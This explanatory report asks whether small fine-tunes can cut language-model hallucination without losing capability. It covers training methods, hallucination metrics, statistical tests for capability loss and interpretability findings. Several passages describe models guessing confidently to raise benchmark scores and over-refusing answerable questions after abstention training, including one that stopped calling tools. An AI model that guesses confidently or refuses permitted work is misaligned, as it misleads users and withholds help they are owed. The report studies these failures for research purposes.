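# Can Fine-Tuning on a Few Thousand Examples Reduce Hallucination Without Costing General Capability?

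## What is a small targeted fine-tune, and what counts as less hallucination?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They draw each token from probabilities they compute from the text so far. They answer a wide range of questions well, but they also produce false statements that read like true ones. Researchers call these false statements hallucinations.

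Most work to reduce hallucination happens inside very large training programmes. A small targeted fine-tune is much cheaper and means training a finished model a little further on a few thousand examples targeting this behaviour. Whether it works depends on both the training and how hallucinations are counted, because a model can make fewer false statements by learning more facts or by answering fewer questions.

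### From pretraining to a small fine-tune

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, developers run the model over trillions of tokens of text and repeatedly nudge the weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. Most of the model's knowledge of the world comes from this stage. The result, a base model, continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training is all the training after that. A small targeted fine-tune is post-training on roughly a thousand to ten thousand examples, and it usually starts from a model that has already been through full post-training.

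Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model a prompt with a finished answer and raises the probability of that answer. It minimises the sum of −log p over the answer's tokens, where p is the probability the model assigned to each token. Pretraining uses the same calculation on different data. To teach abstention (declining to answer, or saying that one does not know), a developer makes "I don't know" the answer to some of the questions.

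Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on pairs, a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. For one pair the loss is

−log σ( β · [ log( p(better) / p₀(better) ) − log( p(worse) / p₀(worse) ) ] )

Here p is the probability under the model in training, and p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. The loss therefore depends on how much each answer's probability has changed from its starting point. It can fall even while both answers become less likely, as long as the worse one drops faster.

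In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers instead of learning from supplied ones. A program, a person or another model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often subtract a penalty for KL divergence, a measure of how far the new output probabilities have moved from the old ones. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a lucky guess scores the same as a right answer based on knowledge. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) criticises the usual right-or-wrong reward for this and adds a term that penalises misplaced confidence.

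LoRA determines which weights are trained, and it can be combined with any of these methods. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every entry of a weight matrix W. LoRA leaves W fixed and trains an addition to it, so the layer uses W + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, B has 4,096 × 16 entries and A has 16 × 4,096, for a total of 131,072, or less than 0.8% of the number in W. B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins, and removing BA later restores the original model.

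In a small targeted fine-tune, "small" refers to the amount of training data, regardless of what share of the model's weights changes. The Allen Institute for AI published the full post-training data for its Olmo 3 models in November 2025. The supervised stage alone has roughly two million examples, not counting the preference pairs and RL data. Five thousand examples would be about 0.25% of the supervised stage.

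### What counts as a hallucination

In this report, a hallucination is a confident statement by a model that is false or unsupported. It is extrinsic if it conflicts with the world and intrinsic if it conflicts with a text the model was given. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives an example of each. In the extrinsic example, three popular chatbots were asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and gave three different wrong titles. In the intrinsic example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the word was in the prompt. A more common intrinsic hallucination is a summary containing a figure that contradicts the document.

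Extrinsic and intrinsic hallucination call for different remedies. Abstaining is sensible when the model never learned a fact, but not when the answer is in a document the user supplied, which the model should use more accurately. A fine-tune that teaches a model to abstain may therefore reduce extrinsic hallucination a lot but do little for the intrinsic kind.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination in two steps, one for each stage of training. For pretraining, they start by observing that base models rarely misspell words but often invent birthdays. Spelling follows patterns but birthdays do not, so a model cannot work out a birthday it never saw.

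To turn this into a theorem, the paper brings in a sorting task: given a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, say which are which. Any language model can do this after a fashion, if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. The result, for training text without any errors, is

rate of false output ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

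where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. For birthdays that ratio is small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration: it is the gap between how much probability the model puts on the statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur in the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. A base model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must then produce false ones. In a simplified setting the bound becomes quite concrete. If 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the corpus, one should expect the base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

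The inequality holds for any base model, but it makes errors unavoidable only when δ is small, meaning the model is well calibrated. A program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions and outputs "I don't know" for everything else never hallucinates. Post-training can move a model in that direction, but doing so makes δ large. The theorem therefore explains where hallucinations come from, but not why they survive the later training that should have removed them.

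For that the paper turns to grading. Suppose a model's best answer has probability p of being right. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one or a blank. Answering is then worth p on average and abstaining is worth nothing, so answering pays whenever p is above zero, even for a birthday guess at 1 in 365. Now let a wrong answer cost L points. Answering is worth p − (1 − p)L, which is positive exactly when p exceeds L/(1 + L). To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence t, the grader sets the penalty to

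L = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, 75% needs 3, and 90% needs 9. (The preprint prints 2 for the middle value, which must be a slip. The version that appeared in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, has 3.)

Few tests penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give some. They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess freely when the test rewards guessing and abstain when errors are heavily penalized.

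The mathematics of this second step is a few lines long, and the authors call their own proof trivial. The argument depends on an empirical premise, that developers choose data, methods and finished models by such scores. There is some evidence that the scores can favor a model that makes more errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language summary of the paper, compares two of the company's models on the question set SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard sorted by accuracy would therefore rank o4-mini first. The comparison provides less evidence about whether anyone trained o4-mini to rank higher.

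The *Nature* version adds an experiment on four of the strongest models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. It kept the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't. All four models gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. The experiment involved no training, but any method that works by withholding doubtful answers, including a small fine-tune, faces the same tradeoff.

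### What three common tests measure

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, consists of 4,326 factual questions with short answers. For example, one asks for the years in which Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. A grading model marks each response as right, wrong or not attempted. The standard questions don't include a stated penalty for errors, and developers often report only the accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that the test's makers did not intend it to be reported this way.

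FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, evaluates longer texts. It breaks a biography into short single claims, checks each against Wikipedia, and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. This measures precision, so a biography with nine of ten claims supported scores 90%, while one with forty of fifty supported scores only 80% despite containing 31 more supported claims. Prompts that the model declines are left out of the average. A fine-tune can therefore raise FActScore by making answers shorter or vaguer, and a gain means little unless the number of claims is also reported.

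AA-Omniscience is a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently of their makers. The original version had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The models had no search or other tools. Unlike the plain SimpleQA prompt, this one tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, so a hallucination here is a wrong answer from a model that was explicitly allowed to abstain.

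A grading model puts each response into one of four classes. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and an answer that pleads uncertainty counts as not attempted. A response that names two candidates but says that it does not know also counts as not attempted. With c correct, p partly correct, i incorrect and a abstained, the paper defines

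index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index adds a point for each right answer, subtracts a point for each wrong one, and gives zero for an abstention. This is a penalty of 1 in the previous section's formula, so the index rewards answering only when the model's confidence is above 50%. The hallucination rate, by contrast, covers only the questions the model failed to answer correctly, and is the share of those it answered wrongly. If partly correct answers are left aside, the rate is wrong / (wrong + abstained).

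A model that refuses every question scores 0 on the index, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the paper. Jackson and colleagues point this out and add that no real model came close to refusing everything, since even the most reticent one attempted 42% of the questions.

The current version has 3,000 questions, and its index is called the Net Score. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* states that results from this version are not comparable with those from the old one. The lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page in autumn 2026 was 4%.

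Sources use these terms differently enough to mislead readers. OpenAI uses "rate of hallucination" for wrong answers as a share of all questions, which this report calls the error rate. On the SimpleQA figures above, gpt-5-thinking-mini has an error rate of 26% and a hallucination rate of 26/78, or 33%. For o4-mini, the rates are 75% and 99%.

### A worked example: knowing more and guessing less

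Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions and gets 400 right, gets 500 wrong and abstains on 100. After a small fine-tune, it gets 360 right, gets 200 wrong and abstains on 440. The starting figures are close to those of GPT-5 at its high setting when AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025. It got 39% right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, which works out to about 49% of all questions answered wrong.

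The table compares the invented fine-tuned model with two other invented models. One abstains exactly as often as the fine-tuned model, but randomly selects which questions to skip from those it used to answer. The other matches the fine-tuned model's error rate by learning facts.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 400 | 500 | 100 | 50% | 83% | −10 |
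| After fine-tuning | 360 | 200 | 440 | 20% | 31% | +16 |
| Abstaining at random | 249 | 311 | 440 | 31% | 41% | −6 |
| Learning more facts | 700 | 200 | 100 | 20% | 67% | +50 |

The fine-tuned model guesses less but has learned nothing. The fine-tune looks like a success by either rate, since hallucination drops from 83% to 31% and the index rises by 26 points, but the model also gives 40 fewer correct answers.

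The random abstainer halved its hallucination rate, from 83% to 41%, without any ability to tell which answers were likely to be right. But it also lost 151 right answers, and its index barely moved. The fine-tuned model lost only 40 right answers while removing 300 wrong ones, so it does distinguish between them. The main achievement of a good abstention fine-tune is this selectivity, which the hallucination rate alone can't measure.

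The model that learned more facts makes exactly as many errors as the fine-tuned one and gives nearly twice as many right answers. Its hallucination rate is still more than double, because it guesses two times out of three when it doesn't know the answer. The hallucination rate measures how often a model guesses in those cases and depends very little on how much it knows.

Models with the same accuracy can have different hallucination rates. Grok 4 and GPT-5 (high) both had 39% accuracy at the launch of AA-Omniscience, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. That difference in guessing accounts for about ten points on the index. Jackson and colleagues found that, among models with downloadable weights, accuracy rises clearly with size, but larger models do not consistently hallucinate less. OpenAI gives an intuitive reason: a small model that knows no Māori can easily decline a question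 in Māori, whereas one that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer.

Whether the invented fine-tune was worth it depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. At L points per wrong answer, the old model scores 400 − 500L and the new one 360 − 200L. The two are equal at L = 0.13, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 12%. A user who minds a wrong answer even a seventh as much as they value a right one should prefer the new model. With no penalty, as on most benchmarks, the old model scores higher. At a penalty of 3, which suits someone who wants answers only above 75% confidence, the new model still guesses far too often and scores 360 − 600 = −240, below the zero it would get by never answering.

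Composite scores can also reward abstaining. Artificial Analysis now counts AA-Omniscience accuracy for 10% of its overall Intelligence Index and one minus the hallucination rate for another 5%. Under these weights, the hypothetical fine-tune would lose 0.4 points for lower accuracy and gain 2.6 for a lower hallucination rate. The random abstainer would lose 1.5 and gain 2.1, so its score would also rise, even though it is plainly worse at answering questions than the fine-tuned model.

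Totals like these also don't show which questions changed. The simplest explanation is that 300 wrong answers and 40 right ones became abstentions. But the totals would be the same if the model now correctly answered 60 questions it used to get wrong, and abstained on 100 it used to get right and 240 it used to get wrong. In that case the model would have learned something, but it would also be withholding far more right answers than the net loss of 40 suggests. Only a question-by-question comparison can distinguish the two cases.

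You also can't tell from the totals what happened to the 40 lost answers. They may be over-refusals, where the model could still answer correctly but now declines. Or the training may have damaged the model's memory, which would be a capability regression, an unintended loss of skill. Running the test again with an instruction to always give a best guess can help distinguish the two cases. If the right answers come back, the fine-tune has mostly changed when the model declines, and a different prompt can reverse that. If they don't, the model has probably lost some of what it knew.

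## How can lost capability be detected?

Telling a fine-tuned model to always give its best guess helps distinguish over-refusal from lost memory, but only for the questions on one test. The training may also have damaged skills that no hallucination test covers, such as arithmetic or following instructions. Papers on small fine-tunes usually address this with a few benchmark scores and a statement that the model did not degrade. That statement is meaningful only if the paper specifies which skills the developer tested, which model served as the baseline, and the smallest loss the tests could have detected.

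Authors often don't report the smallest loss their tests can detect. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a version of the open model Qwen3-8B trained to write code for FORM, an algebra program. After training, the model scored 2.6 points lower on 9,183 questions from the knowledge test MMLU, 1.5 points lower on 200 school mathematics problems and 0.6 points lower on 164 programming problems. The authors conclude that their method "effectively prevents catastrophic forgetting", but the MMLU drop is about 240 questions, too many to be due to chance. The other two drops are three questions and one question. On tests that small, the mathematics score would have had to fall by 5 or 6 points, and the programming score by about 10, to be distinguishable from noise, so smaller losses in those skills could have gone undetected.

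### The usual checks and their blind spots

Most developers choose from the same public tests.

| Check | What the model does | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answers 14,042 four-option questions on school and professional subjects | Anything the model has to write out, and rare facts |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answers 198 graduate-level science questions | Small losses, and everything outside biology, chemistry and physics |
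| IFEval | Follows instructions that a program can verify, in about 500 prompts | Whether the answer is any good |
| Mathematics (GSM8K, MATH) | Solves problems with one final answer | Factual knowledge, clarity of explanation |
| Coding (HumanEval, MBPP) | Writes short functions, which a program then runs | Work in a large codebase, long tasks with tools |
| Open-ended chat (AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard) | Writes answers that a judge model compares with another model's | Factual errors that the judge overlooks, originality |
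| Safety tests | Responds to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
| Over-refusal tests | Responds to harmless requests that look harmful | Abstention on ordinary factual questions |

The last row is a particular problem for abstention training because a model could pass every over-refusal test built for safety and still decline to answer easy factual questions, such as what the capital of Australia is.

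None of these checks involves hours of agentic work, in which a model plans, uses tools and recovers from its own mistakes. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

A model can keep its scores on several tests while losing a lot on another. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used RL to reduce hallucination in Qwen3-8B and compared several rewards on ten benchmarks. When the reward was the share of an answer's claims that retrieved documents supported, the model stayed within a point of its old scores on GSM8K and both coding tests, but its AlpacaEval score fell from 54.7 to 42.2. The model had learned to write vaguer answers, which contain fewer errors but are less useful. A developer who checked only GSM8K and code would have missed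 this. The average over all ten benchmarks barely reflects it either, falling only from 61.6 to 59.6.

Precision scores such as FActScore can reward short answers, so length and detail need separate measurements. Under the reward that Chen and colleagues recommend, the average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so the missing claims were mostly wrong. Judge models can't replace these counts because they can penalize factual errors too little. When Chen and colleagues corrected a factual error in one answer, a judge model's score for it rose by only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10.

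Even scores on two standard tests can move in opposite directions. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models to produce random outputs with the right frequencies. Their MMLU scores rose on average, but their GSM8K scores fell from 0.49 to 0.32 with one version of the training and to 0.41 with another. Changes in over-refusal are also hard to predict. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), public fine-tunes of both Llama and Qwen models lost more than 9 points of general capability on average, but the Qwen fine-tunes got worse on over-refusal by 20.1 points, while the Llama ones improved by 2.6.

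*Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) reports the most worrying example for abstention training. Small models were trained to call software tools, partly on public data that contained stock refusals. The refusals taught one model not to call tools. Its accuracy on one part of an outside benchmark fell from 88.0% to 31.4%, while its results on tests from the training domain looked perfect. Filtering out the refusals brought accuracy back to 84.8%. Abstention training also uses examples of declining, so developers should check for the same problem.

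A model's score can drop because it has stopped following the test's answer format, even if it has kept its knowledge. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, looked at individual answers from models trained heavily on code. Some models gave a number where the test wanted a letter, or put the answer inside a program, and the grader marked these answers wrong. Losing the ability to follow a format is a real regression, but it needs a different fix from forgotten facts. Reading a few dozen of the newly wrong answers is usually enough to tell which problem the model has.

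### How large a difference is noise?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random sample from a much larger pool that the developer could have asked. We want to know the model's accuracy on the whole pool. A test with n questions estimates it with a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the accuracy. About 95% of such estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. If two models take the test independently and have similar accuracy, the standard error of the difference between them is √2 times larger.

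At 70% accuracy, a score on the 14,042 questions of MMLU has a standard error of 0.39 points, and the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of 0.55 points. The two scores must therefore differ by about 1.1 points to be distinguishable at the 95% level. On the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, they must differ by about 9 points. GPQA-Diamond is the only test that Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) cites as evidence that a safety-trained model kept its capability.

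A true loss must be larger than these thresholds to be detected reliably. If the true loss is exactly 9 points, the measured loss will be less than 9 about half the time. To be detected four times out of five, the true loss has to be about 2.8 standard errors rather than 1.96. Miller estimates, under fairly favourable assumptions, that a test needs about 970 questions to detect a 3-point difference this reliably.

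Related questions make a benchmark score less precise. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads one passage may get many of its questions wrong. Miller found that the true standard error on DROP was three times what the simple formula gives. Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmark papers and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

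### Comparing the same questions before and after

A fine-tuned model is nearly the same as its original, so the two mostly get the same questions wrong. Treating their scores as independent ignores this overlap. If b of n test questions went from right to wrong after training and c went from wrong to right, accuracy fell by (b − c)/n. Questions whose result stayed the same don't affect this difference.

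If the training did no net harm, each changed question was as likely to change in one direction as in the other, like a coin toss. From this Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, derive the standard error of the difference:

√( d / n ), where d = (b + c)/n

So d is the share of questions whose correctness changed. Two unrelated models with 70% accuracy would differ in correctness on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of questions, and setting d to 0.42 gives the same thresholds as before. A smaller d makes the comparison more precise. The table gives the smallest difference, in percentage points, distinguishable from zero at the 95% level.

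| Test | Questions | Independent scores (70% accuracy) | Paired, 20% changed | Paired, 10% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| IFEval | 500 | 5.7 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 9.0 | 6.2 | 4.4 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 9.9 | 6.8 | 4.8 |

The 20% column is a reasonable default. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared a very large number of model pairs and found that the paired standard error is usually about as large as the standard error of one model's score. At 70% accuracy, that corresponds to a d of 21%.

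The coin-toss argument also gives an exact test, a one-sided version of McNemar's test. In *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026), a Gemma model was fine-tuned to use tools. Of 100 general questions, it then missed 21 that it had answered correctly before and correctly answered 4 that it had missed. If the training had been harmless, a result like this would be as likely as getting at least 21 heads in 25 coin tosses, which is about 1 in 2,000. The 100 questions were enough to detect the loss only because it was as large as 17 points.

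Testing on more questions makes much smaller losses detectable. Kübler and colleagues used 20,000 to 25,000 questions to test models that had been compressed to run faster. They could distinguish drops of 0.8 points, and in one case 0.3 points, from noise.

When a test has few questions, a developer can still reduce the noise by having the model answer each question several times and averaging the scores. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Wang calculates that pairing and averaging together lower this threshold on HumanEval from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Miller advises against removing the randomness by making the model always choose its most probable token, because this changes the behaviour under test and can even increase the noise that comes from the choice of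 questions.

Harmon and colleagues argue that developers should report both b and c, because learning one fact does not cancel out forgetting another. On multiple-choice tests, however, some of these changes are due to luck. A model that scores 70% on four-option questions, and guesses whenever it doesn't know, knows 60% of the answers and guesses another 10% correctly. If it guesses again after training, it will miss three quarters of the questions it had guessed correctly, so 7.5% of all questions will go from right to wrong even though it has forgotten nothing. Harmon and colleagues subtract a correction for this, but their formula multiplies the 10% guessed correctly by the overall error rate of 30%, so it removes only 3%, which is probably too little.

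### Showing that nothing was lost

Suppose GPQA-Diamond shows a paired drop of 2 points, with 10% of answers changed. The drop is not significant because it is below the table's threshold of 4.4 points. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 2.4, so a loss of 5 points would also fit the data well. Halsey (2025) points out in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that an ordinary significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no difference, but not for it. A smaller test is also more likely to give a non-significant result, so accepting such results as proof of no loss rewards developers for testing less.

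An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the model has changed by at least some margin Δ, and checks whether the data rule this out. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting the margin from the smallest effect anyone would care about, then using two one-sided tests, one for a loss larger than Δ and one for a gain larger than Δ. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives a simpler method: declare the margin before running the experiment, compute the 95% interval for the difference, and check that all of it lies between −Δ and +Δ. A developer who fine-tunes a model would welcome a gain, so they only need to check that the lower end of the interval is above −Δ. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test.

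With a margin of 1 point, an MMLU drop of 0.3 points with 10% of answers changed would pass, because the interval extends only to a loss of 0.8 points. The GPQA-Diamond result above would fail even with a margin of 5 points. If training changes 10% of answers but does no harm, a benchmark needs about 7,800 questions for the model to have an 80% chance of passing with a 1-point margin, and about 2,000 with a 2-point margin. GPQA-Diamond is only large enough for a margin of about 6 points, which most people would not call "no loss".

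A difference can also be statistically significant but small enough to ignore. *NOLLI* (2026) compares models on the same puzzles in Korean and English. Four models showed a significant difference between the languages, but none of these differences exceeded 4.8 points, well within the paper's margin of 10. That margin suits the puzzles, whose difficulty bands have the same tolerance, but it would be far too wide for a claim about lost capability.

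A developer has to fix the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise they could choose one slightly wider than the interval. *PRISM* (2026), a study of tool-calling models, added a 7-point margin at a reviewer's suggestion after the main results were known, so it labels the analysis exploratory. Researchers who did not fix a margin in advance can report the tightest margin their data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does, and let readers decide whether it is tight enough.

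### Choosing the baseline and the checkpoint

A fine-tuned model that may replace the original should be compared with the original, and both must run under the same conditions. When Kübler and colleagues ran an unchanged Llama model twice, rounding errors flipped 1.3% of its results between right and wrong. Changing the software or hardware raised this to as much as 2.8%. Numerical precision can matter more, since the original Gemma model in the tool-use experiment scored 84% in 16-bit arithmetic and 87% in 8-bit. A baseline score copied from a launch announcement may also come from a different prompt and settings, and it doesn't allow a paired comparison.

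However, comparison with the untouched model can't show why a skill declined, because any extra training may do some harm, whatever the examples contain. To isolate the effect of the examples, researchers fine-tune a second copy of the model in the same way on generic data. The HypoTermInstruct experiments do this, replacing generic instructions with examples of admitting ignorance. Kovalenko and Redchych used a similar control when they tested three methods of training on bad tool calls, including DPO, against a copy given more ordinary SFT. None of the three beat the control on any held-out set of tasks. But this kind of control can't show that no capability was lost, because if both copies lose 5 points, the comparison shows no difference between them.

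A training run's result can also depend on its random seed. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed and, on one set of factual questions, found statistically significant differences in score more often than chance would explain. So a significant loss after one run shows that the resulting model got worse, but only repeated runs can show whether the training recipe caused the loss.

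Training produces a series of checkpoints, or saved versions of the model. Choosing one by its test scores tends to make those scores overstate its ability. If ten checkpoints are equally able and their scores scatter by about 2 points (one standard deviation), the highest scorer will on average look about 3 points better than it is, which is enough to hide a real loss of 3 points. Chen and colleagues stopped training when a checkpoint fell by more than 10% on any of their utility benchmarks, and they reported results on the same benchmarks. This is a sensible way to train, but it makes the reported scores weaker evidence that the method preserves skills. It is cleaner to choose the checkpoint on one set of questions and report results on another.

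### Pairing each request with a legitimate twin

A model trained to decline requests should be tested both on requests it should decline and on similar ones it should answer. Scale AI built such a test for profiling, in which a model sorts people by guessed traits such as religion. The test pairs each of 260 requests that the model should decline with a lawful request for the same task without the profiling. For dangerous requests, the company used its benchmark FORTRESS, which has 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless ones that resemble them. After safety training, one model's over-refusal score on the harmless prompts rose from 8.0% to 12.5%, an increase that testing on the dangerous prompts alone would not have revealed.

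The same design works for hallucination. One question might ask for the birthplace of an invented chemist, and its twin for the birthplace of a real one. The tester first has to confirm that the model reliably answered the twin correctly before fine-tuning, because abstaining would be reasonable if it didn't know the answer. A pair counts as a success only if the model declines the first question and answers the second correctly. A model that always abstains scores zero, and so does one that never abstains. A model that abstains at random on half of all questions passes at most a quarter of the pairs.

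The two questions should differ only in whether the model could have learned the answer. If all the invented chemists have unusual names, a model can pass by abstaining whenever a name is unusual, and it will then wrongly abstain on questions about real people with unusual names. Learning to abstain in one situation may not transfer to others. Kovalenko and Redchych's models learned to decline when a tool they needed was missing, but this did not teach them to decline off-topic requests.

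### The minimum for a claim of no loss

A credible claim needs at least the following checks, all with question-by-question comparison against the untouched model:

- All of MMLU, plus a large set of short factual questions with an instruction to always answer. A 1-point margin is realistic for MMLU.
- Mathematics and code, with a few thousand questions in total or several answers to each. This should allow margins of 2 or 3 points. GPQA-Diamond is a useful addition but can't carry the claim.
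- IFEval, and a comparison of open-ended answers that also reports their length and the number of correct claims.
- At least one set of long tasks with tools. Wang notes that such tests often have fewer than 1,000 tasks, and one well-known test has fewer than 100. With 100 tasks and 20% of results changed, the uncertainty is about 9 points either way, and the developer should report it.
- Harmful requests with harmless twins, and unanswerable questions with answerable twins. Even if a model completes all 260 of 260 legitimate requests, its true refusal rate could still be about 1%.

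The developer should decide in advance how much capability loss is acceptable, and choose the checkpoint using data other than the test data. A control model trained on generic examples is necessary only if the developer also makes a claim about what caused a change.

Each skill has to pass separately, because an average can hide a collapse in one of them. This is stricter than looking for losses test by test, which risks false alarms. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, a harmless fine-tune has a 40% chance of failing at least one. Kübler and colleagues offer several ways to combine tests when looking for losses. Pooling all the questions works best when the damage is spread across skills, and looking at the largest drop works best when the damage is limited to one skill.

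A claim that capability was preserved should match what the tests could detect. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) is a good example. It used 500 to 700 questions per test, enough to rule out that training had changed which questions the model can solve by more than about 2 to 3 percentage points beyond ordinary noise. It therefore claims that capability was preserved "within the resolution of this evaluation". *Safe Error Correction for Language Models* (2026) similarly limits its claim of no degradation to three benchmarks and excludes a fourth, where the unmodified model had answered 0 of 200 questions correctly and its score could not fall.

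## Why might a few thousand examples be enough?

Full post-training can take millions of examples, but a few thousand might be enough to reduce hallucination because they would teach a behaviour rather than facts. Five thousand examples of people's birthdays teach a model at most five thousand birthdays, and don't help with anyone else's. (Training on facts the model doesn't already know can even increase hallucination, as the next section explains.) Abstaining when it doesn't know the answer, by contrast, is a single rule that the model can apply to every question. If a model's internal activity already differs between questions it can and can't answer, training only has to connect that difference to what the model writes.

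The argument could fail if the internal signal is weak or tracks something other than knowledge. It could also fail if training teaches the model to rely instead on some pattern that often goes with ignorance, such as a rare name.

### Signals inside the model

The simplest sign that a model knows an answer is that it keeps giving the same one. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) had the open model Qwen2.5-7B answer each question once in the normal way and 20 more times with some randomness. They measured confidence as the share of the 20 that agreed with the first answer. They scored this measure by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. On the quiz questions of TriviaQA, agreement scored 90%, where chance is 50%, so the model's behaviour contains a lot of information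 about what it knows that a user who sees only one answer doesn't get.

Probabilities can carry the same information. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 finding by Kadavath and colleagues that larger models give reasonably well-calibrated probabilities to multiple-choice options. But a model without post-training may not express this information in words. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) found that a language model of classical Chinese gave invented historical events much lower probability than real ones. Yet the model used more words of uncertainty on questions it knew than on questions it didn't, because classical authors used such words as a rhetorical convention.

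More direct evidence comes from a model's internal activity as it reads a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the models' internal activity into many components, which often respond to one recognisable thing each. Some components were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. The component that best picked out unknown names responded to a made-up player called Wilson Brown.

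Ferrando and colleagues found these components in the base model, before it was trained to decline questions, and then manipulated them in the chat version. When they boosted the unknown-name component, the smaller chat model declined nearly every test question. Removing the component from the weights made the model decline far fewer questions about unknown names than usual. This suggests that post-training connected abstention to components the model had already developed in pretraining. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

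Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They prompted it about which sport Michael Batkin plays, using a name unfamiliar to the model. It wrote that he plays pickleball when the prompt was a plain sentence to complete, but declined to answer when the prompt was a question from a user. During the user's question, a group of components that the researchers label "can't answer" was active, apparently by default for any user's question. When the question was about Michael Jordan, components for familiar names and known answers suppressed this default, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers activated those components during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

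The same mechanism can cause hallucinations. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper he didn't write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it declined. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the components for familiar names, and suppressing those components strongly enough made the model decline that request too.

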